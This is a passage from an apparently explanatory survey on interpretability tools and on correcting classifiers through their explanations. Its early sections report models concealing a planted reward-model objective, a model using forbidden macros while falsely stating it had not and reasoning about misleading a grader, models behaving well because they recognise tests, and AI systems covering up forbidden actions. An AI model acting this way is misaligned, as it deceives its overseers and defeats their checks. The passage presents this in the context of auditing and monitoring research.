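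That edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the model had been told in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activity. Steering the model with the difference between the vectors for the two descriptions produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did.

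### The hidden-objective exercise

When researchers plant a fault in a model, they can check their findings against a known answer, as with the planted shortcuts in image classifiers. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue a hidden objective. Other researchers, who did not know the objective, then tried to find it.

The model was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented paper from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The biases included a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor might easily notice the chocolate, but wins only by discovering that the model's odd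 behaviours are all attempts to do what it believes reward models will score highly.

Interpretability tools did help auditors win earlier versions of this game, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Fraser-Taliente et al., 2026) explains that the tools did so by leading them to the training data responsible. The paper cites an experiment in which automated auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own training data and failed with one trained on data without the synthetic documents. The successful SAE may have mainly helped the auditors search for incriminating documents. A real fault might not come from such documents, or might come from too few to find.

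In 2026, the team repeated the exercise with automated auditors based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They trained the text-translation tool on general data only and gave some of the auditors no access to the model's training data. These auditors identified the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool, and in under 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help.

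This is a limited advance on earlier tools. Even with the tool, auditors who lacked the training data failed more than five times out of six. The verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its parameters already contained some knowledge of the invented paper. The choice of layer also mattered: explanations from a tool trained on a later layer included individual biases but never reward models. The researchers had extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from internal activity, which they thought was undervalued under the earlier rules. Auditors who could search the corpus containing the synthetic documents did well without the tool, often finding the documents almost at once.

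### Tracing unwanted behaviour to its cause

Anthropic has also used these tools on faults that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In the Russian case, the verbaliser's descriptions referred to the user as a native Russian speaker long before the model answered, and before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. The descriptions led them to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which confirmed the cause.

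In another investigation, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Its internal activity suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the conflict and had not planned to mislead the user. An attribution graph supported the claim that the model already had an answer before the tool call. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while it read the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than the features for the tool's result did.

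The instructions for one of Claude Mythos Preview's training tasks forbade macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The verbaliser's output described the model as reasoning about how to mislead a grader, although the model's visible output contained no such reasoning. This claim is more serious than the one about arithmetic and harder to verify.

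Google DeepMind's team has reached more reassuring conclusions in some cases. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that a model's apparent self-preservation came from ambiguous instructions. Changing the instructions and observing the behaviour may be enough to reach such a conclusion, without examining the model's internals.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, which would make its good behaviour in tests less informative. Their tool found such signs on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations that users agreed to share. Nobody can observe a model's suspicions directly, so the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic, which should reduce suspicion. The rate fell or stayed the same on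 every test, though several of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise. The percentages are better for comparing tests than for estimating how strongly a model suspects it is being tested.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

For several years, SAEs were the field's main hope for fully explaining a model's internals. But their reconstructions were never exact, and what they left out evidently affected the model's predictions. In 2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated that replacing the activity at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction typically made a language model as poor at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

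In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAEs with probes on a practical task. The task was to detect harmful requests hidden in jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They trained their detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on new kinds. They expected a detector built from a few readable features to do better on the new kinds, because it would have less opportunity to learn shortcuts. But it did worse than an ordinary linear probe, which performed nearly perfectly.

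This result goes against the common expectation that an interpretable model will be more robust because its features correspond to concepts. This may be because the SAE had already discarded part of the information the probe used. The experiment doesn't show whether a model trained from the start with readable parts would have the same problem.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried a wider range of tasks. SAEs at first looked promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods without SAEs did about as well. The researchers had wanted SAEs to do better, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they recall being repeatedly misled by good results that disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

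Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs that score well on the standard measures have found real features. They first built artificial activity from 3,200 known features, packed into 100 numbers, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE accounted for about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the features, and one of them found only 3. The fourth, TopK, which fixes the number of active features for each input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were made much rarer than others, as they are in real models, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others between 7% and 9%, almost all of them the most common ones.

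They next trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with three partly random versions. The first had fixed random feature directions, and the second had fixed random encoder weights. In the third, the feature directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

| Measure | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activity | 0.79 | 0.85 |
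| Automatic score for feature labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The test resembles the one in which Adebayo and colleagues randomised a classifier's weights and some heatmaps hardly changed. It is milder, because the partly random SAEs still learned from the model's activity through their remaining parts. Trained SAEs may therefore still find something, but the small gaps in the scores show that a high score is poor evidence that an SAE has found the features the model uses.

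SAEs are still useful, but for fewer tasks. Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that they are good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but do worse than probes and steering when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. There is also less agreement that models need to be translated into new features at all. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), describes some of the evidence for reading neurons directly. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. Having fewer active neurons would make them easier to list, although a short list can still be wrong about which of them mattered.

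### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Two researchers may find different circuits that both reproduce a model's behaviour exactly and pass every test. For example, a network that answers "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on might check that at least one is on and that not both are. Or it might check separately for "only the first is on" and "only the second is on", and answer "yes" if it finds either. Both procedures always give the right answer, so we can't tell from the answers alone which one the network follows.

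Circuit researchers hope to settle such questions by looking inside the network. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour with no error, and more than one valid interpretation of a single circuit. They also started with candidate algorithms and checked whether changing the matching parts of the network had the effects each algorithm predicted. Several algorithms passed perfectly, and a single algorithm could match several different parts of the network equally well.

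Caraker and colleagues found that feature rankings were unstable when retraining produced a different model. Here, the model stays the same but still has multiple explanations. Tiny networks on artificial tasks may be unusual, but recent work on larger networks has found a related problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of a chosen group of neurons in pre-trained language models. Setting the neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activity with activity from other inputs. Heatmaps have the same problem when software must substitute something for a missing feature.

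*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make and found that the evidence for circuits was not robust to these changes. The resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they were not merely different descriptions of one mechanism. A company that gave a regulator one such circuit as *the* explanation of its model's behaviour might have submitted a different one if its analyst had made different choices.

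If suppressing a feature changes "Green" to "Red", that result still holds for that prompt, whatever other circuits exist. But it doesn't show that the circuit is the only mechanism at work, which someone would need to show to rule out a hidden one.

### Why two teams changed direction

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 improving the accuracy and sparsity of sparse autoencoders, but wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that in hindsight it could not tell what a better score was worth. The remaining errors showed no sign of disappearing. Models also compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. Many methods explain the prediction of a single token, but the behaviour that now concerns safety researchers may develop over long reasoning and many tool calls. The team saw progress on models designed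 to be interpretable, but saw no sign that the techniques would become efficient enough to use on the most capable models.

Its main example of a better approach came from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model recognised the tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers removed a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had computed the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Their understanding of the model was very incomplete, but it was enough to show that the 0% was misleading.

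The team now chooses tasks whose results it can check, such as finding a planted goal or predicting which change to a prompt will stop a bad behaviour. In a companion post, Google DeepMind's researchers describe interpretability as good for qualitative insight but weak on completeness and precision. They would therefore use it to investigate whether a model acted maliciously in a particular incident, rather than to prove that a model is safe in general. Shah and Farquhar report that the team has since helped put probes into production to detect misuse. The team no longer prioritises research on SAEs, but it still releases them for outside researchers.

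Anthropic's change a year later had partly different reasons. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led to such acts, and Anthropic has to explain them publicly. Reading what a model writes may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

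Google DeepMind's researchers put more weight on preserving written reasoning. Shah and Farquhar argue that it should remain informative on tasks that a model can't solve without it, which include many of the dangerous ones. The figures for Mythos 5.2 suggest that the number of such tasks is falling, but they don't show how fast. Both groups are preparing for models whose written reasoning no longer gives an observer enough information.

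Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. In May 2026 Anthropic considered natural language autoencoders too computationally intensive for large-scale monitoring during training, because they generate hundreds of tokens for every vector they process. By December, tools that translate activity into text were becoming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. Its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

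## How can a person correct a model through its explanations during training?

In explanatory interactive learning (XIL), a person who notices that a classifier relies on a source tag can mark the tag, and the next round of training uses the mark. Users of the email sorter EluciDebug could change a word's weight directly. A deep network has no single weight for a source tag, so the software has to convert the correction into new training examples or a new term in the loss.

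### The loop and its three cases

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, built their loop on active learning, in which the training software chooses the examples that a person should label. Training starts with a few labelled examples, a large pool of unlabelled ones and a limit on the number of rounds. Each round has five steps:

1. The software selects an example from the pool, usually one the model is unsure about.
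2. The model predicts its label.
3. An explainer such as LIME shows which parts of the example counted towards the prediction.
4. The person checks both the prediction and the explanation, and corrects them if necessary.
5. The software adds the result to the labelled examples and trains the model again.

Suppose the example is a photograph of a horse. If the model predicts "horse" and the heatmap highlights the horse, the model is right for the right reasons and the person does nothing. If it predicts "car", the person supplies the correct label. Teso and Kersting don't ask the person to correct the heatmap in this case, though it might help explain the error. If the model predicts "horse" but the heatmap highlights the source tag, the model is right for the wrong reasons, and the person marks the tag as irrelevant. Ordinary active learning can't handle this last case, because it only lets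 the person correct the label, which is already right.

Retraining a large network after every photograph would be slow, so practical systems collect corrections in batches. Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, describe XIL as a debugging session followed by an update. Teso and Kersting suggest hiding the explanations for the first few rounds, when the model has learned so little that its explanations could confuse the person.

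Selecting uncertain examples is a poor way to find shortcuts, though it makes sense for collecting labels. A classifier that relies on source tags is likely to be confident about tagged photographs, so the software would rarely show them to anyone. Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) therefore tried two ways of choosing five photographs per round in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*. One picked uncertain cases, and the other picked cases that the model got right with more than 90% confidence.

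Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, describe a related problem in which a model is confidently wrong about a whole group of examples because its training data included nothing like them. The software then keeps selecting borderline cases from groups the training data already covers. The model improves on those, and the person watching gets too good an impression of it, which Popordanoska and colleagues call narrative bias. They propose showing the person a summary of the whole model instead, such as clusters of examples with the predicted label for each, and letting the person choose what to correct. This takes more computation, because the software has to update the summary as the model changes, and more effort from the person, who has to study it and search for bad examples.

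### Teaching by counterexample

Teso and Kersting's method is called CAIPI, after the caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes. LIME gives each part $j$ of the example a weight $w_j$, and the correction is the set

$$\mathcal{C} = \{\, j : |w_j| > 0 \text{ and the person considers part } j \text{ irrelevant} \,\}$$

For each part in $\mathcal{C}$, the software makes $c$ copies of the example, changes that part in each copy and keeps the label. Two irrelevant parts and $c = 3$ give six new examples. If the copies of a horse photograph have random pixels in place of the tag but keep the label "horse", the tag no longer helps the model to classify them.

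The software can fill the part with random values, a fixed value, or the same part of another example from the same class. Swapping in a corner from another horse photograph would usually remove the source tag, because most of the horse photographs had none. If they all had one, the swap would put a tag back.

Satriani and colleagues changed the background of each selected photograph with a series of effects, such as inverting its colours or reducing the number of shades, and left the person untouched. They made one, three or five copies of each selected photograph, for a total of 25 training pictures per round.

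Counterexamples work with any model and any explainer because they change only the training data. But the original photographs stay in the training set with their tags, so the tag still predicts the label there. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) compared six correction methods in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* and found that counterexamples needed the most feedback and were more sensitive to incomplete marking. If a person marks only half of the tag, every copy still contains the other half, and the model keeps learning the shortcut from the new examples.

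### The right-reasons penalty

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put the correction into the loss instead:

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{reasons}} + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first two parts are

$$L_{\text{answers}} = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk} \log p_{nk}, \qquad L_{\text{reasons}} = \sum_{n,d} A_{nd} \Big(\sum_{k} \frac{\partial \log p_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}\Big)^2$$

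The index $n$ runs over the $N$ examples, $k$ over the classes and $d$ over the input parts, such as pixels, so $x_{nd}$ is part $d$ of example $n$. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to that class. The mask $A$ holds the person's corrections, where $A_{nd}$ is 1 if part $d$ is irrelevant in example $n$ and 0 otherwise. The model's parameters are $\theta_i$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weights of the second and third terms.

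The first term is the usual loss for a classifier, and the third is a common way to keep parameters small. The second term, which contains the correction, measures how much a slight change to each marked pixel would alter the log probabilities, and adds the square of that amount to the loss. Unmarked pixels add nothing to this term, so an unannotated example affects only the first term. Ross and colleagues penalise the marked parts instead of deleting them because people draw masks imprecisely, and a deleted region might have contained something useful.

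The sum over classes has an odd effect when there are only two. Let $p$ be the probability of "horse" and $z$ the score that the network converts into $p$ with the logistic function. The sum inside the brackets is then

$$(1 - 2p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_{nd}}$$

which is zero at $p = 0.5$, however strongly the tag affects $z$. A model could therefore escape the penalty by being undecided about everything. Ross and colleagues report that when $\lambda_1$ is much too large, the model indeed does no better than guessing.

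Developers can't choose $\lambda_1$ in the usual way, by keeping the value that gives the highest accuracy on held-out examples, because those examples normally contain the same shortcut, and a model that ignores it may do worse on them. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about the same size. In most of their experiments this meant a value of 1,000, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

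### A worked example

A model with two weights is small enough to solve by hand. Each example has a genuine feature $x_1$ and a shortcut $x_2$, and in training both equal the label, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The model's score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the sign of the score is its answer. The squared error is the same for every example, so training minimises

$$(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + 0.1\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$$

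where the second part keeps the weights small. The two features are equally useful, so both weights come out at 0.476. Now suppose that the shortcut reverses after training, so that $x_2$ is $-1$ whenever the label is $+1$. The two features cancel out and the score is 0, which is no answer at all.

If a person marks $x_2$ as irrelevant, training can penalise the gradient of the score with respect to $x_2$, which is $w_2$ in this model. Adding $1.0 \cdot w_2^2$ to the loss gives $w_1 = 0.840$ and $w_2 = 0.076$. When the shortcut reverses, the score has the correct sign and a magnitude of 0.763.

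Counterexamples have a similar effect. If $x_2$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, the average squared error on the new examples is $(1 - w_1)^2 + w_2^2$, so randomising the feature penalises $w_2$ without an explicit penalty term. With one counterexample for every original and the squared error averaged over both, the score after the reversal is 0.833. This is slightly better than the score with the penalty, but the advantage depends on the numbers chosen here.

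Next, add a feature $x_3$ that is an exact copy of the shortcut but that nobody has marked.

| Training | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | Score after the shortcut reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.476 | 0.476 | none | 0 |
| Penalty on $x_2$ | 0.840 | 0.076 | none | 0.763 |
| Counterexamples for $x_2$ | 0.885 | 0.052 | none | 0.833 |
| Unmarked copy $x_3$, penalty on $x_2$ | 0.456 | 0.041 | 0.456 | −0.041 |
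| Unmarked copy $x_3$, penalty on both | 0.780 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.638 |

With the penalty on $x_2$ alone, the model relies on $x_3$ as much as on the genuine feature, $x_1$. When both copies reverse, the score is −0.041, a wrong answer. Strengthening the penalty on $x_2$ can't fix this, because $x_1$ and $x_3$ end up with equal weights however large the penalty is, and the score after the reversal never rises above 0. Training on counterexamples that randomise only $x_2$ also gives a wrong answer. The correction has to cover every feature that carries the shortcut, as in the last row, where the person has also marked $x_3$.

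This is a good reason to repeat the loop. After the first correction, an explanation of this model would give $x_3$ a weight of 0.456, and the person could mark it next. Friedrich and colleagues had a similar experience with photographs of skin lesions. After they had penalised reliance on coloured patches beside the lesions, they noticed dark corners in the pictures when they looked at the heatmaps. But a person can only mark what the explanation shows. LIME's explanations in CAIPI list a limited number of parts, and a heatmap can't separate two properties of the same region. Satriani and colleagues treated everything outside the pictured person as irrelevant, but this didn't rule out clothing, which a classifier may well use as a shortcut to gender.

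### Small changes and large ones

The model in the worked example is linear, so a small gradient guarantees that the tag has a small effect. In a neural network, the penalty, like a gradient heatmap, accounts only for slight changes to the tag, not for its removal.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) shows how the penalty can fail, using a small network and two features, one of them irrelevant. Near every training example, the boundary between the classes ran parallel to the irrelevant feature's axis, as the penalty required. Elsewhere it curved, so a larger change in that feature could still change the predicted class. Strong smoothing (a larger $\lambda_2$) straightened the boundary, but smoothing also restricts the model's ability to learn things it should.

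Heo and colleagues instead train the model to withstand larger changes to the marked parts:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big\{ \ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon \odot m_n), y_n\big) \Big\}$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary loss, and $m_n$ is the mask for example $n$. The change $\epsilon$ can alter each part by at most $\kappa$, and multiplying it by the mask confines it to the marked parts. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much this second term counts. In effect, the software looks for the most harmful counterexample within these limits and trains on it. Finding the exact maximum is usually too hard, so the software may average over random changes, search for a harmful one by following gradients, or calculate a bound on the worst case. The bound takes little computation but works well only for networks of a few layers.

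Random changes become less effective when a shortcut covers many pixels. Heo and colleagues prove this for a linear model with $D$ marked features, each equal to the label, and one genuine feature that equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. After training with random changes to the marked features, the genuine feature has the weight

$$w_{\text{genuine}} = \frac{K}{K + D}$$

With $K = 10$ and $D = 90$, this is only 0.1, and the marked features share the other 0.9. The random changes to the 90 features average out, so the mean of those features still predicts the label better than the genuine feature does. Replacing the whole corner with the same corner of a randomly chosen photograph would avoid this, because the pixels would all change together. Heo and colleagues combine their method with the gradient penalty.

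### Choosing the explainer

The two ways of teaching a correction differ in how fast the explanation method must be. CAIPI explains only the examples that a person will see, so it can use a slow method. The penalty requires a new explanation of every marked example each time training uses that example. Ross and colleagues tested two methods on a laptop with a small network and 784-pixel pictures, and found that LIME took 1.54 seconds per explanation and an input gradient took 0.000045 seconds. At those speeds, explaining 60,000 training pictures once would take about 26 hours with LIME and less than three seconds with gradients.

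Input gradients work on any differentiable model, but they score single pixels, and people don't think about pictures pixel by pixel. Schramowski and colleagues moved the penalty to the network's last convolutional layer, the one that Grad-CAM uses. They take the derivative with respect to that layer's activity $h_{nd}$ instead of the pixel $x_{nd}$, and the mask covers cells of a coarse grid. The coarse grid suits the rough regions that people mark, though a small tag may share a cell with a hoof. Using this layer also restricts the method to convolutional networks.

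Another version of the penalty, called Right for Better Reasons, uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects an output. These functions require second derivatives, and Friedrich and colleagues found them very demanding to compute. The researchers also had to limit the size of the loss to keep training stable.

A correction made through one explainer may not show up in another's explanations. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023) therefore adds up the penalties from several explainers, each with its own weight. The person needs to draw only one mask, but each additional explainer adds computation and another weight to set.

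### "Ignore this" or "look here"

A person can also mark what the model should use. A method called HINT compares the heatmap $E_n$ with a mask $M_n$ of the relevant region and adds the average squared difference to the loss:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (E_n - M_n)^2$$

This kind of feedback could in principle reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts that nobody has noticed. In the worked example with the copy $x_3$, if the person marks neither shortcut but knows that $w_1$ should be 1, we can add $(1 - w_1)^2$ to the loss. Training then gives $w_1 = 0.913$ and a weight of 0.041 on each shortcut, so the score after the reversal is 0.830. The shortcuts get little weight because the genuine feature already explains the label almost completely.

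But the result depends on knowing the right weight. If the person thinks $w_1$ should be 0.5, the copies get 0.249 each and the score after the reversal is −0.021. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink irrelevant gradients partly because nobody knows in advance how large the relevant ones should be. In many models, even the relevant gradients should be small for examples far from the boundary between classes.

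It is often easier to recognise a wrong reason than to specify the right one. Schramowski and colleagues worked with plant scientists on pictures of sugar beet leaves lying on agar, a jelly. In the early stages of a disease, even an expert can't be certain which part of a leaf should count as evidence, but the jelly around it clearly shouldn't.

Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), in *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, compared the two kinds of feedback and found "ignore this" more valuable. They point out that annotation can take hours or days, since training often needs hundreds or thousands of pictures and the regions differ between pictures. But if a source tag always appears in the same corner, a program can mark it automatically.

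### Masks made beforehand and feedback during training

Many experiments described as interactive involve no interaction. The researchers already have a mask for each training picture, often from a public dataset, and the software uses the masks as if a person had just drawn them. Satriani and colleagues, for example, used existing outlines of the people in their photographs. Ready-made masks make experiments easy to repeat, but in practice an expert who has to draw them all in advance may spend days outlining regions that the model would never have used.

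*Interactive Learning from Explanations with Adaptive Guidance* (Moazen, Lavoie-Cardinal and Durand, 2026) describes a method for collecting feedback that depends on the model's current explanations. The expert places a few points where an explanation highlights something irrelevant, and the software uses them to approximate the relevant region. With a simulated expert, the method matched or exceeded methods that had the true regions from the start, with fewer interactions. Real experts might do less well because they can get tired or misread a heatmap.

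Pesenti and colleagues tested how well people give quick feedback. In two studies, a total of 713 participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face. They had six seconds per photograph to confirm the box or drag it to the right place, so a session of 40 photographs took at most four minutes. Their corrections were generally satisfactory. The classifier was fictitious, so the studies don't show whether such corrections would improve a model. The task also required less knowledge than, for example, marking a tumour.

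The number of corrections matters as much as the time each one takes. In a test with tiny coloured pictures, Ross and colleagues had to annotate about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, to make a network switch from one rule to another. Most of the small batches the network learned from contained few annotated examples. When the researchers included some in every batch, annotating 50 was enough. People can also start correcting a model after ordinary training, which avoids retraining a large model from the beginning.

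Neither method guarantees that the model will follow a correction exactly. In the worked example, the marked shortcut keeps a weight of 0.076. One principle Teso and colleagues list for such systems is to always honour feedback, because people may stop giving it if the system ignores it. Another is that changes should be easy to reverse. EluciDebug's users can reset a word's weight immediately, but undoing a correction to a neural network requires removing the mask or the counterexamples and training the network further.

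### Corrections to text models

People can read and mark the words in a text more easily than the pixels in an image. Ross and colleagues trained a network to sort newsgroup posts into those about atheism and those about Christianity, and found that "edu", a common ending of university email addresses, counted towards atheism. A person could mark "edu" as irrelevant, then use either the penalty or counterexamples with the word replaced to teach the network to ignore it.

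People who annotate text more often mark the words that justify a label, known as highlights or rationales. According to Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, the usual way to train on highlights is to add a term

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EXP}} = \sum_{i} \text{dist}(a_i, \hat{a}_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the person's score for word $i$, usually 0 or 1, $\hat{a}_i$ is the model's attribution for that word, and dist measures the difference. This covers both kinds of feedback, because the model loses for neglecting a highlighted word and for relying on any other. Alternatively, one network can learn two tasks with mostly shared parameters: predicting the label and predicting which words a person would highlight. Nothing in that arrangement forces the network to use the highlighted words when it predicts the label.

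Highlights can't express everything a person knows. One dataset pairs the sentence "A 2-3 year old blond child is kneeling on a couch" with the claim that the child has brown hair, and the correct label is "contradiction". A person can highlight "blond" and "brown hair", but needs a sentence to explain that the label is correct because a blond child doesn't have brown hair.

Most commonly, a program translates such sentences into rules, such as one that assigns a text to a class if one word appears near another. The rules then label texts that nobody has read, with some errors. One explanation can therefore produce many training examples, but someone has to supply the translation program. In a different design, the model first generates an explanation and then predicts the label from that explanation alone. This brings the model closer to built-in interpretability and requires it to generate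 an explanation for every new text, even after training.

Hartmann and Sonntag cite a 2007 study in which annotators took twice as long to label documents and highlight the reasons as they did to just label them. They suspect that writing explanations takes even longer, but found no study that measured it. The extra time doesn't guarantee a good explanation, because explaining a label takes deeper knowledge than choosing it.

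## Does correcting explanations make models rely on the right things?

After a person marks the source tag as irrelevant and training continues, researchers can compute a new heatmap to see whether the corner is still bright. They can also change the tag and see whether the classifier's answers change. Changing the tag is the better test of reliance, but it requires test pictures in which the shortcut is missing or no longer matches the label. Researchers usually lack such pictures unless they planted the shortcut themselves.

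### The first results

Schramowski and colleagues published an influential set of experiments in 2020. They began with fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes, and added a decoy square of 4 by 4 pixels to a random corner of each picture. In the training pictures, the square's shade depended on the class, so a network could classify the clothing from the square alone. In the test pictures, the shade was random. A simple network trained without corrections got 97% of the training pictures right but 48% of the test pictures. Adding one counterexample per training picture raised the test accuracy to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%, the same as with the right-reasons penalty.

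A program, rather than a person, supplied the feedback in this experiment, and the feedback was always correct and covered every irrelevant part of the picture. The result therefore shows how well perfect corrections can work against a shortcut that occupies its own area of the picture.

The next experiment used PASCAL VOC photographs of horses, cats, birds, buses and dogs, where only the horse pictures had source tags. After training with the penalty, the heatmaps no longer highlighted the tag, but accuracy on the test photographs fell from 78% to 73%. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the tag was still a useful clue, and ignoring it should lower accuracy somewhat. The penalty might also have harmed the classifier in other ways. Pasting the tag onto other photographs, as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done, would help to distinguish these two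 explanations.

The third task was to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from infected ones in hyperspectral pictures, which record many more wavelengths than an ordinary camera. The network's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) was 99%, which the researchers found suspicious for such a hard task. For infected leaves, its heatmaps highlighted the agar around the leaf, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar did reflect light differently around infected leaves, but there is no agar in a farmer's field. A plant physiologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, and a program applied this rule to every picture. The corrected network reached 95%, and its heatmaps now highlighted the leaf, often the spots.

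The researchers had no leaf pictures without the clue, so they painted over the background of the test pictures.

| Test pictures | Can the shortcut still help? | No correction | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, random squares | No | 48% | 82% to 85% |
| Photographs with source tags | Yes | 78% | 73% |
| Leaves on agar | Yes | 99% | 95% |
| Leaves, background filled with the average of whole pictures | No | 50% | 82% |
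| Leaves, background filled with the average of backgrounds | No | 81% | 87% |

Giving the same answer for every leaf would score 50%, so the uncorrected network was useless with one filler. With the other filler, it still scored 81%, and the correction added only 6 points instead of 32. Part of the drop may have happened because the filled pictures were unfamiliar to the network, a problem that also distorts attributions computed by removing features. But the corrected network did better with both fillers, as expected if it relied less on the background.

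Correction worked less well on ordinary colour pictures of the leaves. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and no penalty setting the researchers tried made the network ignore the agar in the background completely. The corrected hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths that an ordinary camera doesn't record, so the colour network couldn't use them in place of the agar.

### Comparing the methods

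Friedrich and colleagues tested six correction methods on three image datasets. Two contained handwritten digits and clothing, both with planted squares, and the third contained real photographs of skin lesions, some with coloured patches beside the lesion. Every training image came with a correct mask. One of the methods, CDEP, penalises attributions from contextual decomposition. The figures are test accuracies in percent.

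| Training | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| No squares in the pictures | 98.8 | 89.1 | not available |
| Penalty on input gradients | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| Penalty on influence functions | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 |
| HINT (reward for the relevant region) | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |
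| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |

All six methods removed most of the damage on the digits, and all but HINT did so on the clothing. HINT, which gives the network feedback on where to look rather than what to ignore, had no effect on the clothing. Hagos and colleagues also found that feedback on what to ignore worked better for both accuracy and explanations. The skin pictures are a partial exception, since Friedrich and colleagues judged HINT's heatmaps better than the penalty's. They recommend combining both kinds of feedback.

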